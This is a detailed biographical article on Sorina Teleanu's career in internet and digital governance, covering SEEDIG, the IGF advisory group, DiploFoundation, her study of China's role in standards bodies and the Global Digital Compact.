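# Sorina Teleanu: career and work in digital and AI governance

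## How did Sorina Teleanu come to work in internet governance?

Sorina Teleanu is a Romanian specialist in internet and digital policy and the Director of Knowledge at DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit in Geneva that trains diplomats and researches digital policy. Earlier, she advised the Romanian Parliament on technology law, represented Romania on a committee of governments that deals with domain names, and helped start a forum on internet policy for South Eastern Europe. According to her College of Europe biography, she has worked in the field for more than 15 years.

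### The institutions

Internet governance means setting rules, standards and policies for running and using the internet. No single authority is in charge of it. Governments, companies, engineers, civil society and academics all take part in what people in the field call a multistakeholder process.

Much of the present arrangement for internet governance goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summits of 2003 and 2005 on digital development and the follow-up process they started. At that time, the internet was managed mainly by the United States and ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the domain name system that lets users reach a computer by typing a name. Developing countries objected that they had little influence over this. Nitin Desai, who chaired the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance, traced the Internet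 Governance Forum (IGF) to that objection, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Retrospective*.

The IGF is an annual UN meeting where all these groups discuss internet policy as equals. It produces only discussion, not binding decisions, so a good deal depends on its programme. The UN Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) to advise him on the programme. Governments also have their own committee within ICANN, the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which advises ICANN's Board on public policy but leaves the decisions to the Board.

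### A parliamentary post without a technical background

Teleanu earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in international relations and European studies at Lucian Blaga University in Sibiu, according to the IGF's speaker biography, *Sorina Teleanu*. The fullest account of the years that followed is the Internet Society's *Profile on Sorina Teleanu*. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, wrote the profile to advertise a training programme she had taken. The profile is undated, but it mentions preparations for an IGF meeting in Brazil, which places it in 2015. Its praise needs some discounting, but its facts about courses and posts agree with the other records.

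After university she joined the staff of the parliamentary committee on information and communications technology. She thought her policy degrees had helped her get the job. She had studied science and mathematics at school but, she told the Internet Society, "had no background in technology", and she spent her first year reading. None of her biographies gives the year she started. If the count of 15 years is right, it was around 2010 or somewhat earlier.

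The work covered privacy, data protection and individual rights. It also included writing EU internet rules into Romanian law, so Teleanu began by helping to implement international rules on the internet. An EU directive sets a result that every member state must reach but leaves each parliament to pass its own law to achieve it. National committee staff therefore spend much of their time on texts that other people negotiated.

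### How courses led to posts

She then heard about Diplo and took its online course on internet governance. She went on to attend a summer school, which SEEDIG's later biography *Sorina Teleanu* identifies as the European Summer School on Internet Governance. Through Diplo she found the Internet Society's Next Generation Leaders programme, for people aged 20 to 40, and won a place on its online course, *Shaping the Internet*. Her fellow students came from many countries, and she learned from them how much the same issue could differ from place to place.

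The Internet Society also chose her as one of its ambassadors to the IGF, and later as a returning ambassador. This helped her raise internet governance inside the Romanian Parliament and introduced her to the staff of the IGF Secretariat, the UN office in Geneva that supports the forum. She later worked for the Secretariat as a fellow and as a consultant. She was still working for Parliament during the fellowship, according to an undated author note from the Internet Society, which describes her as a civil servant working on technology legislation. The note lists her main interests then as critical internet resources, e-government, privacy and data protection, and freedom of expression.

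She also went through ICANN's fellowship programme for newcomers. She later sat on the committee that selects the fellows, according to the IGF's biography *Teleanu, Sorina*, which dates from a period when she was freelancing.

The link between the training and her work with the Secretariat is fairly direct, since she met the people there while serving as an ambassador. It is harder to credit the training for her seat on the GAC. The Internet Society's account places the seat after the training, but GAC seats belong to governments, and her job in Parliament was probably at least as good a reason for Romania to choose her.

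### Romania's alternate on the GAC

Teleanu served on the GAC from 2011 to 2016. During a week of meetings in Singapore in March 2014, for example, the GAC dealt with government objections to several of the many new domain endings ICANN was introducing. Sixty-one members attended, including Romania, according to the ICANN GAC's *GAC Meeting Minutes* (2014). India wanted ICANN to drop an application for .ram on religious and political grounds. A committee of ICANN's Board had allowed .wine and .vin to go forward, and the GAC found at least one breach of procedure in that decision. The argument over .wine and .vin ran into the last day and pushed other items off the agenda.

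Other items were close to Teleanu's work in Bucharest. ICANN's contracts obliged registrars, the firms that sell domain names, to retain customer data in ways that conflicted with some national privacy laws. Several governments asked ICANN not to penalise firms waiting for an exemption. Eight days before the meeting opened, the US government had announced that it would hand over key domain name functions to the global multistakeholder community. A US official spoke to the committee about the announcement. Several members welcomed the announcement, and some wanted better ways for developing countries to take part in the transition.

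The minutes do not record who spoke for Romania. The Internet Society's account of Teleanu's part mentions one subject, the use of alphabets such as Cyrillic in domain endings, which later came up again in her regional work.

Her biographies differ on her title. The College of Europe calls her "a representative" of the Romanian government, while the IGF, SEEDIG and the Internet Society call her an "alternate representative", meaning the person who stands in for the main delegate. The Singapore attendance list doesn't settle the point because it names only countries and organisations. "Alternate" is very likely correct, since the Internet Society used the word in 2015, while she held the post, and it is more exact; an alternate is still a representative in the loose sense. Several of the biographies that use "alternate" share whole sentences and probably go back to a single text, so their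 number is weak evidence.

### SEEDIG

The South Eastern European Dialogue on Internet Governance (SEEDIG) is the best documented of the projects she helped build. Europe already had a continental counterpart to the IGF, the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG). SEEDIG's founders argued that a pan-European meeting could easily pass over questions that mattered more in their region than in the rest of Europe. Domain names in Cyrillic, Greek, Armenian and Georgian scripts are a good example. The founders also wanted more people from the region to take part in the global bodies.

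SEEDIG's *Multistakeholder Internet governance* (2015), the report on the first meeting, describes the preparation in detail. People from the region met on the margins of three ICANN meetings, in London, Los Angeles and Singapore, and at the 2014 IGF in Istanbul. After Los Angeles they set up a mailing list, which the Serbian domain name registry hosted. A call for volunteers on that list in December 2014 produced an executive committee of five:

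- Iliya Bazlyankov, of the Bulgarian company UNICART
- Lianna Galstyan, of the Internet Society's Armenian chapter
- Aida Mahmutović, of a civil society foundation in Bosnia and Herzegovina
- Dušan Stojičević, of the Serbian registry
- Teleanu, of the Romanian Chamber of Deputies, the only one of the five from the government side

By the time of the meeting the wider planning group had about 60 members from 15 countries in the region.

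The committee had no budget of its own. It arranged to hold the meeting in Sofia on 3 June 2015, the day before EuroDIG opened there, and EuroDIG's budget covered the €9,233 cost, about half of which went on travel. The Council of Europe paid for a further 12 people to attend. Sharing a venue also let two of SEEDIG's four sessions feed directly into EuroDIG workshops.

Teleanu gave one of the welcoming addresses and moderated the opening session, which introduced newcomers to internet governance (SEEDIG, 2015). The other sessions covered national multistakeholder arrangements, the human rights of internet users, and domain names in non-Latin scripts. The difficulties raised in the domain name session were partly technical, since email often failed with such addresses and search engines did not always recognise them.

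About 150 people from 38 countries attended in person, 73% of them from South Eastern Europe and its neighbourhood. The Internet Society's figure of 19 countries covers only that region. Civil society made up 36% of participants and governments 31%.

In the organisers' survey afterwards, all the respondents wanted SEEDIG to continue, and 63% were satisfied with the content and format of the sessions. Only half were satisfied with the interaction between panels and audience, and one complained of panellists "talking at an audience". The report does not give the number of replies, but all its percentages and average scores are rounded multiples of one eighth, which suggests that eight people answered, or possibly sixteen. There were 150 people in the room, so the survey is weak evidence of what attendees in general wanted.

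One participant, Matei-Eugen Vasile of the Romanian Association for Technology and Internet, noticed that some people who spoke clearly did not know the subject and then dropped out of the discussion. He took this as a sign of how badly the region needed such a meeting.

Teleanu appears to have been one of five founders who shared the coordination of SEEDIG, and probably one of the busiest. The Internet Society wrote that SEEDIG's first meeting came about "largely due to the efforts of Sorina Teleanu", and that the Society's own training had helped make those efforts possible. The Society had an interest in that account. Its director for Europe, Frédéric Donck, had met Teleanu while planning an event in Bucharest, later supported the SEEDIG organisers, and spoke in the session she moderated. SEEDIG's report describes a collective effort with five coordinators, but names only Teleanu as the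 contact person for the whole process.

The IGF recognised SEEDIG as a sub-regional initiative within months of its first meeting. Annual meetings followed in Belgrade in April 2016 and in Ohrid in May 2017. At the IGF in December 2016, Teleanu moderated a session on how SEEDIG should develop. Digital Watch's *SEEDIG* (2016) lists her affiliation at that time as Diplo, so she had left Parliament at some point in the preceding year or so, which fits the end of her GAC service in 2016.

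She later chaired the executive committee. Under the rules that SEEDIG (2017) approved that September, the committee coordinates the annual meeting and the work between meetings. Members serve two-year terms and may stand again, with half the seats up for election each year. She was chair by 2018 and still held the position in 2020, when the sixth meeting took place online.

### Two terms on the MAG

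Teleanu had worked with the MAG before she joined it. In 2015, as a volunteer for the IGF Secretariat, she helped some MAG members plan a session where countries and regions with their own versions of the IGF could compare their experiences.

Teleanu joined the MAG in March 2018, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 28 new members for that year's forum, as reported in The Financial's *UN Secretary General appoints ICC BASIS representatives to IGF Multistakeholder Advisory Group*. The IGF's *MAG 2018 Members* lists her as a first-term member in the civil society group and as chair of the SEEDIG committee. Three years earlier, she had been classed as government because she was a parliamentary official. Bazlyankov and Galstyan were also on the MAG in 2018, so three of SEEDIG's five founding coordinators were advising on the global programme. This was a considerable change for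 a region that had complained of going unheard, though Bazlyankov had been appointed in an earlier round and was already in his third term.

The UN announced the next renewal on 19 November 2018, and the IGF's *MAG 2019 Members* lists Teleanu in a second term. She did not serve a third. A footnote in the IGF's *MAG 2020 Members* records that she had resigned, but gives no date or reason. Most of the people who joined with her, 25 of 28, stayed for a third term. She remained chair of SEEDIG, and the forum's website for 2020 gives her occupation as independent consultant.

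## What has she done at DiploFoundation, and what does its Director of Knowledge do?

Teleanu took one of her first internet governance courses at Diplo. After leaving Parliament, she worked there as a researcher, then freelanced for a few years before returning to join the team that runs the organisation.

### Diplo, the GIP and Digital Watch

The governments of Malta and Switzerland set up Diplo in 2002 to give small and developing states more say in international affairs. It has trained more than 7,500 people from 208 countries and territories, according to Digital Watch's *DiploFoundation*. While a large foreign ministry can send a specialist to each digital negotiation, a small state's mission in Geneva may have one diplomat covering all of science and technology. Diplo designs much of its training for diplomats in that position.

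Switzerland still co-finances Diplo, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Malta*. Malta pays for scholarships, and the Ford Foundation began giving general support in 2020. Diplo's income that year was about €2.3 million, according to its *Annual Report 2020* (2021). Diplo calls itself independent in its entry on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (*DiploFoundation & Geneva Internet Platform*). But its five-member board includes the Swiss ambassador to the UN in Geneva and Malta's ambassador to Switzerland, according to Diplo's *Annual Report 2023* (2024).

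The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) is a Swiss government initiative that Diplo operates. According to the GIP, the Swiss foreign ministry and communications office started it in 2014 to strengthen Geneva as a centre for digital policy. The canton of Geneva also supports it. Jovan Kurbalija is both executive director of Diplo and head of the GIP, so the daily work of Diplo and the GIP is hard to tell apart.

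The GIP launched its Digital Watch observatory, the website dig.watch, in September 2015 (Geneva Internet Platform, 2015). The site sorts more than 50 policy issues under seven headings, such as cybersecurity and human rights, using a scheme that Kurbalija first drew up in 1997. In 2023 it carried over 3,500 news updates, about ten a day. Its audience also grew that year, but Diplo's annual report puts the rise in users at 58% in one passage and 90% in another, while the totals it prints work out to 72%.

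### When she worked there

Recent biographies describe Teleanu as advising the Romanian Parliament and then joining Diplo, but they leave out that she left Diplo and returned.

She was already at DiploFoundation at the time of the SEEDIG session in December 2016. The next month, she and Aida Mahmutović, another of SEEDIG's founding coordinators, contributed to a newsletter from the Geneva Internet Platform and DiploFoundation (2017). Her name also appears in the two organisations' *Top digital policy developments in 2017* (2018), published in January 2018. Later biographies from SEEDIG and the IGF give her title in this first period as Digital Policy Senior Researcher, but neither dates the job.

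The SEEDIG biography, written while she was on the MAG, lists the Diplo job as a past one, so she probably left Diplo between January 2018 and early 2020. The MAG's 2018 list gives her SEEDIG role rather than Diplo, which slightly favours a date early in that range.

SEEDIG listed her as an independent consultant in 2020, but she still had ties to Diplo. Diplo's 2020 annual report lists her among its lecturers and tutors, not its staff or managers. The report describes a summit held in June 2021, so Diplo finished it in the middle of that year. If the list of people was equally current, she was still not on the staff then.

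Her return to Diplo is harder to date, but she was back by 2023 and probably by 2022. A biography in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2022 High-Level Track*, used for the 2022 and 2023 meetings, places her at Diplo without giving a title. She also wrote reports for Diplo in 2021 and 2022, but she could have written them as a consultant.

Teleanu was Director of Knowledge by 2024, when Diplo's annual report for 2023 listed her under that title as one of seven members of its coordination team. The equivalent team in the 2020 report included a Director of Research, Katharina Höne, but she had since taken a job elsewhere, and the later team had no such post. Teleanu may have taken over some of Höne's work, but neither report connects the two jobs.

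### The work of the post

The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Parliamentary Track* describes Teleanu's job as Director of Knowledge as researching digital technology and global governance, lecturing to policymakers and diplomats, and regularly briefing the diplomatic community. The College of Europe uses nearly the same words, so both descriptions probably come from one text that Teleanu or Diplo supplied. Her publications confirm the research, and Diplo's annual report confirms that she lectures.

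Most of Diplo's teaching takes place online. Each week, a group of 12 to 30 people reads a text and writes comments and questions in its margins, where the lecturer and other participants reply. At the end of the week, they all meet in a text or video chat. A standard course lasts eight weeks and takes five to seven hours a week. In 2023, students and lecturers wrote 20,041 annotations in 16 courses. The method suits working officials and lets diplomats see how colleagues from other regions read the same text.

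Diplo also trains officials in person. In June 2023 it ran two days of training in New York for 48 participants from 38 countries, partly to prepare their missions for the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact (GDC), the UN agreement on digital cooperation. It taught 56 Ethiopian officials for three days, and on a fourth day they drafted a digital diplomacy strategy for their country. The annual report does not name the teachers on these programmes or list Teleanu's courses.

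According to her biography for IGF 2025, she also teaches a course on digital diplomacy as a visiting professor at the College of Europe, a postgraduate institute of European studies. The College's own profiles of her don't mention the course or when she began.

The Tech Attachés Circle, an informal network of diplomats who follow digital policy at missions in Geneva, regularly attends the briefings. It met for eight of them in 2023. One covered how WSIS, the IGF and the GDC fit together, and others dealt with human genome editing, outer space and neurotechnology. Diplo's Geneva team also held more than 65 meetings and briefings that year at the request of missions and other bodies, including two for the ambassadors leading the GDC process. Giving such briefings is part of Teleanu's job, but the records do not show which of these she gave.

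Other people hold several of the jobs that Teleanu's title might suggest, so it would be a mistake to credit her with running Digital Watch or building Diplo's AI. In the 2023 report, Jovan Njegić heads the AI and data team and Katarina Bojović is Head of Knowledge Ecology. Andrijana Gavrilović is an editor of Digital Watch and has coordinated its team of experts since 2020, according to Digital Watch's *Andrijana Gavrilović*. Some of them may answer to Teleanu, since she is on the coordination team and they are not, but the report doesn't state who manages whom.

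### How Digital Watch covers a negotiation or a conference

Digital Watch gives each major negotiation its own page. The page on the GDC set out the background, the subjects under discussion and the timetable, and staff posted news as the talks went on. Software helps by scanning news articles and summarising the relevant ones. Comparing drafts of an agreement takes closer reading, which Teleanu clearly did herself for the GDC, since her book follows the changes from draft to draft.

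Many sessions run at once at a large IGF meeting, so a small delegation can attend only a few of them. Diplo has reported on the forum every year since 2015 and has used AI to do so since 2023. Software transcribes each session, a language model summarises the transcript, and people check the result. Diplo aims to publish within hours of each session. It also produces a daily newsletter and a final report on the whole meeting. In 2023 it covered 289 IGF sessions in this way.

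For the 2024 meeting in Riyadh, for example, Digital Watch's *IGF Daily Summary for Tuesday, 17 December 2024* (2024) drew on 60 sessions from one day and arranged them by subject. Its coverage of AI governance included a workshop on making national rules compatible, a parliamentary debate on safety, and a poll at another session in which 55% expected the EU's AI Act to become a global standard. The summary also recorded disagreements and proposals, including one for a UN fleet to lay submarine cables.

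The newsletter is signed by the Digital Watch team "with support from DiploAI", Diplo's in-house AI system, so a reader cannot tell who or what wrote a given sentence. The checking missed a sentence that opens a list with "some of the raised issues included" and closes it with "were among the issues raised". That repetition is harmless, but attributing a view to the wrong government in a summary would be more serious, so readers who need to rely on a statement should go back to the recording or transcript.

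Teleanu moderated the main session of the IGF's Policy Network on AI, which had spent the year on a report about liability, environmental sustainability, labour, and how AI rules and systems in different countries could work together. Diplo built an AI assistant to answer questions about the report. The same day, Diplo introduced her new book, a study of the GDC.

On the same day, Diplo introduced a project it calls "knowledge ecology". The IGF had by then met 19 times, and most of what people said there survived only in memories and in videos, reports and transcripts that few people open. Diplo wants to make this material searchable by meaning. It plans to combine large language models with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. It also plans to use ordinary databases and knowledge graphs, which record connections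 between things such as speakers and topics. A researcher could then ask how the arguments about internet shutdowns had changed since the first meetings.

The main obstacle was the poor quality of the old transcripts, which Diplo had to clean with software and manual work before it could use them. In December 2024 the team still had to finish analysing the data and combine the parts into a working system.

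### DiploAI and the experimental drafts of the GDC

DiploAI is built on existing language models, some commercial and some open-source. Specialists in diplomacy, digital governance and language help adapt the models to diplomatic texts, researchers choose the documents that an assistant may draw on, and staff check reports before they go out. Diplo also wants its assistants to show the sources behind an answer so that users can check it. The first meeting Diplo used the system to report on was a UN Security Council session in May 2023.

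DiploFoundation used AI more ambitiously in March 2024, shortly before the UN negotiators received their first full text of the GDC. Its *Global Digital Compact* (2024) contains three experimental drafts of the agreement. DiploAI wrote two of them after a two-day meeting of diplomats in Geneva, using the rapporteurs' notes, the participants' exchanges with an AI assistant on the GDC, and background documents. These drafts, of 1,043 and 2,706 words, were ready two days after the meeting ended. Students negotiated the third at a summer school in Driebergen in August 2023, using AI assistants to work out their positions.

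The two machine-written drafts read smoothly and cover most of the expected topics. The longer one has some specific ideas that probably came from the people in the room, such as language models for local languages in Southeast Asia and a principle that companies should reinvest profits from data in society. It also repeats two principles, one on cultural diversity and one on participation, in nearly the same words.

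Both drafts open in the name of governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers, although only states adopt a UN agreement. Under the longer draft, data centres would stay under national jurisdiction and data would flow freely across borders. Governments disagree about how to balance those aims, and the draft's only guidance is that the first should not "unduly restrict" the second. Real UN texts often contain such wording, but it usually results from bargaining, and here no state had given anything up to get it. The drafts were a quick way to collect what participants had said, and probably a good teaching aid, but they could not show what governments would accept.

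Teleanu's documented work on AI is mostly about policy. She moderated the session in Riyadh and analysed the GDC's AI provisions in her book. Her 2025 biography lists research, lecturing and briefings but does not mention DiploAI. In its 2026 entry on the ITU website, Diplo offers DiploAI as a tool for drafting, reporting and negotiation but names none of the staff behind it. Teleanu may well have helped to test the system or choose its sources, as a senior researcher in a small organisation would, but the public record does not show it.

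## What did her reports on digital standards and African diplomacy find?

In December 2021, Diplo and the Geneva office of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, published Teleanu's *The geopolitics of digital standards*. Some Western governments and researchers feared that China was taking over the bodies that write technical standards. Teleanu counted who took part in those bodies and who ran their committees. She found that China was present in almost all of them but led far less of the work, except at the ITU.

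### Standards and the bodies that write them

A technical standard is an agreed description of how to make or do something. Standards let one company's phone connect to another's network, and a single phone relies on hundreds of them. Most are voluntary. Some emerge from the market, as the QWERTY keyboard did. Others come from standards development organisations (SDOs), where experts negotiate a text and try to reach consensus.

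The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most industries, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Each country has one member in each body, and its companies and academics take part through that member. The ITU is an organisation of governments, but companies and universities can join it and work on its standards directly. Other bodies do much of the standards work for the internet and mobile networks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can join, writes the internet's core protocols, and a partnership called 3GPP writes mobile standards.

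States care who writes standards partly because a company with patented technology in a standard can collect royalties from everyone who uses it, while its competitors may have to redesign their products. Standards bodies generally require patent holders to offer licences on fair terms, but the fees can still be large. Standards also affect privacy and security, for example when an internet protocol does too little to keep messages confidential.

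The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade, though another government can challenge this. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards qualify, but governments generally accept ISO, the IEC and the ITU because they are open to all WTO members and follow principles that a WTO committee adopted in 2000.

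Teleanu writes that these rules practically prevent countries from barring technologies that comply with the three bodies' standards. This overstates the rules a little, because they have exceptions, and by July 2021 only eight of the disputes citing the agreement had led to rulings. Still, a company whose technology is in an ISO standard has a much better claim to access foreign markets. China became more active in all three bodies after it joined the WTO in 2001.

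### How she did the research

Teleanu worked on the study from June to November 2021, with research support from four people, including Kurbalija and Gavrilović. They used membership lists, the SDOs' rules, Chinese policy documents and the proposals they could obtain, as many are confidential. They also held anonymous interviews with 27 experts, including SDO staff, diplomats, engineers and academics.

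Attempts to interview Chinese participants in standard-setting failed, which Teleanu acknowledges as a limitation. This does not affect the counts, but her account of what Chinese companies wanted relies on documents and other people's impressions. Some of those people worked for the SDOs and had reason to defend their procedures.

### Taking part and leading

Any ISO member can join a committee, take part in its meetings and vote. Running the committee's secretariat takes more staff and money than taking part. At ISO the secretariat nominates the chair, who usually comes from the same country. Countries therefore compare their influence by counting secretariats. This is a rough measure, because a secretariat must act neutrally, the members vote on proposals, and a committee on a minor product counts as much as one on AI.

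In November 2021 China took part in 732 ISO committees and subcommittees, more than any other country. The UK was second with 714. But China held only 68 secretariats, about 9% of the total, which put it sixth. Teleanu picked out 100 committees that dealt at least partly with digital technology. China sat on all 100 and ran seven, while the United States ran 24. China also took part in all 22 subcommittees of the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology, but held none of their secretariats.

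The pattern at the IEC was similar. China was active in 188 committees, one fewer than Germany, but ranked seventh in secretariats, with 11 (5.7%).

China may still have been learning how ISO and the IEC work, as Teleanu suggests. Incumbency is probably part of the explanation too, since a country can join a committee whenever it likes but can take over a secretariat only when one becomes available. China had held just six ISO secretariats in 2000. Japan's total rose from 35 to 81 over the same two decades and South Korea's from zero to 20, so China's rise was part of a wider shift towards East Asia. The US total fell from 139 to 98. (Teleanu dates the higher figure to 2000 in one passage and 2020 in another; 2000 fits better with the gradual decline she describes.)

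China was much stronger in the ITU's standardisation sector, where study groups do the work and a rapporteur leads it on each question. Chinese organisations held 29% of the 317 rapporteur posts in 2021, compared with 13% for South Korea and 5% for the United States. In the 2001–2004 period, Chinese organisations had supplied three rapporteurs, while American organisations had supplied 60.

According to the interviewees, Western firms such as BT, AT&T and Siemens had made room for this by cutting back their work at the ITU. Many companies now preferred private consortia, where they could move faster and did not have to negotiate with governments. Chinese authorities reportedly paid companies up to one million yuan a year, about $155,000, for leading work on international standards.

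Some of the payments seem to have rewarded the number of proposals more than their quality, and participants complained that weak Chinese proposals took up time. Others told Teleanu that the quality had improved. Her figures on 5G also show that a simple count can mislead. Huawei had declared more patents as essential to 5G than any other company, but a ranking that weighted patents by how essential they were put Ericsson first and Huawei fifth.

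Teleanu also found that "China Standards 2035" was a research project commissioned by China's standards agency, and that the government had never issued or approved it as a strategy. Western commentators had treated it as a plan for technological dominance. In October 2021 the government published an outline for developing national standards, which *Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and colleagues, 2025) treats as the adopted form of the 2035 strategy. The disagreement is mostly about the label, since the outline set ambitious goals whatever its relation to the project.

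### The New IP proposal

In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese telecoms operators and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to consider designing a new network with new protocols. Huawei called it New IP, after the Internet Protocol (IP), which carries data across the internet. The proposal included addresses of varying length, data packets carrying instructions for the equipment along their route, and many separate networks joined by gateways. It had too little detail to serve as a draft standard.

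Engineers objected that the design would not be compatible with the existing internet and that nobody had shown why the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the same needs. ICANN warned in a technical analysis that any device along the route could see which user was doing what. Huawei confirmed that it envisaged a "shut-off protocol" but said this would let a network under attack send a request to stop the hostile traffic. Critics also feared that a protocol redesigned at the ITU would eventually come under the ITU's management, and so under more government control.

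Huawei and its partners later brought parts of the plan to two ITU study groups under another name, but the groups could not agree to take them up. Teleanu took this as evidence that consensus rules work, and she argued that Huawei had broken no written rule by making the proposal. She thought the company probably wanted a head start in the market. That is plausible, but she most needed a Chinese interviewee for judgements like this one.

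She also pointed out that the European standards body ETSI was working on non-IP networks that would be as incompatible with the current internet as New IP, and that this work had attracted far less attention. Internet providers could already identify users and cut off connections, though New IP might have made both easier. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues agree that political resistance and a lack of technical detail stopped the proposal, but they see it as a warning of how closely Chinese companies, research institutes and the state now coordinate.

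### Facial recognition at the ITU

China Telecom's proposal, also from 2019, was more specific and set out requirements for using facial recognition in video surveillance. Its examples included searching for criminal suspects, checking identities at hotels and railway stations, and tracking people who often appeared at certain places in a shopping mall. The system would store facial features in a database and could compare every image in one collection with every image in another.

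Critics, especially from European countries, said a system able to detect race, skin colour and gender could lead to discrimination. They also complained that the text did not clearly forbid the sale of biometric data. They thought legislators should set the conditions for using such systems.

The proposal began on the ITU's faster approval track, where a standard can pass at the final stage even if one government opposes it. Several governments also argued that a text with consequences for public policy belonged on the traditional track, where a single government can block approval. The ITU confirmed the move to the traditional track in June 2020, and the study group dropped the proposal in April 2021.

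Teleanu then searched the titles of ITU work items from the same period and found 33 that mentioned surveillance, all led by editors from Chinese organisations. The ITU had approved 15 of them and discontinued only two, including the facial recognition proposal. One standard approved in 2019 describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, body features or clothing colour. A joint ISO and IEC subcommittee had also adopted more than 100 biometric standards, some of which manufacturers could use in surveillance products.

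The report's most useful finding is probably that governments had defeated the proposal that made headlines while related work went through with little attention. A title search cannot show how harmful the other items were, and some dealt with ordinary technical matters. But it does show that watching for a few notorious proposals is a poor way to protect human rights.

### Her case against rules aimed at China

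Several people had suggested new rules for standards bodies, such as having staff screen proposals for compliance with human rights, or limiting how many proposals or delegates one participant could bring. Teleanu was sceptical because she thought that participants would learn to use any new rules to their advantage, and that reopening the procedures might produce changes nobody wanted. If only some bodies screened proposals, sponsors could take theirs to one that didn't.

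She recommended measures that would apply to everyone. She said governments should pay for more engineers, small companies, academics and civil society groups to attend standards meetings, and should set up a way for participants to alert them to proposals with political consequences. SDOs should check how every proposal would affect society, whichever country it comes from, and drop work that is obsolete or unlikely to win agreement. She advised participants to try to improve a troubling proposal as well as oppose it, since a rejected text can return in another form or at another body.

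She also opposed attempts to contain China. She argued that if other countries kept it out of international bodies, it would work harder to spread its own standards through bilateral agreements and infrastructure projects abroad. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on other countries being willing to pay for a larger presence in those bodies. Attending many technical meetings is expensive, and Teleanu notes that open bodies tend to favour participants from rich countries.

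### What has changed since 2021

Teleanu's ISO figures are now out of date. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues counted 778 committees with Chinese participation in March 2025, and China had gained 22 secretariats since her count.

| Country | ISO secretariats, November 2021 (Teleanu) | ISO secretariats, March 2025 (Ferreira Gomes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 132 | 134 |
| United States | 98 | 92 |
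| China | 68 | 90 |
| Japan | 81 | 84 |
| France | 79 | 82 |
| United Kingdom | 77 | 76 |

These numbers put China third, although the text of the 2025 study puts it second. *China Standardization* (2026), from SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards, includes newer slides by a former vice-president of China's national standards institute. The slides give China 104 secretariats in early 2026 but place it fourth, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless the two sources counted differently. Either way, China has closed much of the gap that Teleanu found at ISO. The totals do not show whether it also runs more of the digital committees.

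The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), an Australian study based on more than two decades of data, found that China's rise in leadership at ISO and the IEC mostly reflected its growing economy and innovation. Its researchers saw no sign yet that China had captured either body, though they thought the risk could grow. This supports Teleanu's caution. Ferreira Gomes and colleagues are more worried, partly because practitioners told them that China sometimes persuades other countries to vote with it, although the rules forbid this.

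The 2025 study cites Teleanu several times, including on the payments to companies and the role of private experts in Chinese committees. It also repeats her figure of about 870 Chinese committees that mirror those of ISO and the IEC. She had taken it from SESEC, so it was at least three years old when the study presented it as current.

### African digital diplomacy

DiploFoundation's next large study, *Stronger Digital Voices from Africa* (2022), examines how African countries, which have too little say in global digital policy, represent their interests there. The 201-page report includes case studies of eight countries and more than 500 references.

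Teleanu probably wrote the report on African diplomacy with Kurbalija, but a catalogue entry credits only Diplo. This is weak evidence against her authorship, because an online copy of the summary of DiploFoundation's *The geopolitics of digital standards* also credits only the organisation, though she is that report's named author.

The Africa study found that most African countries were at an early stage of digital diplomacy but could build on many existing practices and initiatives on the continent. It recommended that countries mobilise all their people and institutions, including software developers, businesses and local communities as well as diplomats, because much of digital policy takes shape outside meetings between governments.

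Diplo presented the study at the IGF in late 2022. The session's report, IGF's *Strengthening African voices in global digital policy* (2022), distinguishes three settings where African countries need better representation: meetings of governments, multistakeholder forums such as the IGF, and the nongovernmental world of large companies and international civil society organisations. Representation was hardest to achieve in the last, because African countries have few such companies and organisations to speak for them.

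Teleanu had described some African countries as mostly observers in standards bodies, but her data also show that Egypt's telecoms regulator held seven leadership posts at the ITU, one more than Huawei, and that Tunisian organisations held seven vice-chair posts in ITU study groups. The ITU tries to give every region a vice-chair in each group, which probably explains some of these posts. A government can get such a post through diplomacy, but it still needs engineers and companies to write standards proposals.

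A later session on African participation also started from the study, according to eTrade for all's *Strengthening Africa's voices in global digital processes*. The ITU programme entry with the same title lists infrastructure, cybersecurity, AI and data governance as subjects and Kurbalija as moderator. Both sessions involved Diplo's own staff, so they are weak evidence of how much others have used the study.

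## How did she analyse the Global Digital Compact and its plans for AI?

From 2023, Teleanu followed the Global Digital Compact (GDC) through its preparation and adoption. She published analyses of the drafts under her own name while governments were still negotiating. World leaders adopted the non-binding agreement on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN statement on international cooperation. The GDC's five objectives concern digital divides, the digital economy, a safe and open online space, data governance, and AI.

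### From zero draft to adoption

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed the compact in 2021. The preparations included a public consultation and eight thematic discussions in 2023. The ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden led the process as co-facilitators, and Zambia's ambassador later replaced Rwanda's. DiploFoundation tracked the preparations on its page about the compact.

On 1 April 2024 the co-facilitators issued the zero draft, the first full text for governments to negotiate. Revisions followed on 15 May, on 26 June and in July. Companies, engineers and civil society groups could comment, but states made the decisions. DFRLab's *a brave new reality after the UN’s Global Digital Compact* (2024), a commentary from an American research group, complained that speakers from outside government had two minutes each, and that the co-facilitators closed one consultation while people were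 still waiting to speak.

Under the UN's silence procedure, a text counts as agreed if no state objects by a deadline. In the last weeks of negotiations, more than ten states objected to the GDC, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). At the opening of the summit, Russia, with Belarus, North Korea and a few others, proposed an amendment to the Pact, but the General Assembly declined to take it up.

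### Her readings of the drafts

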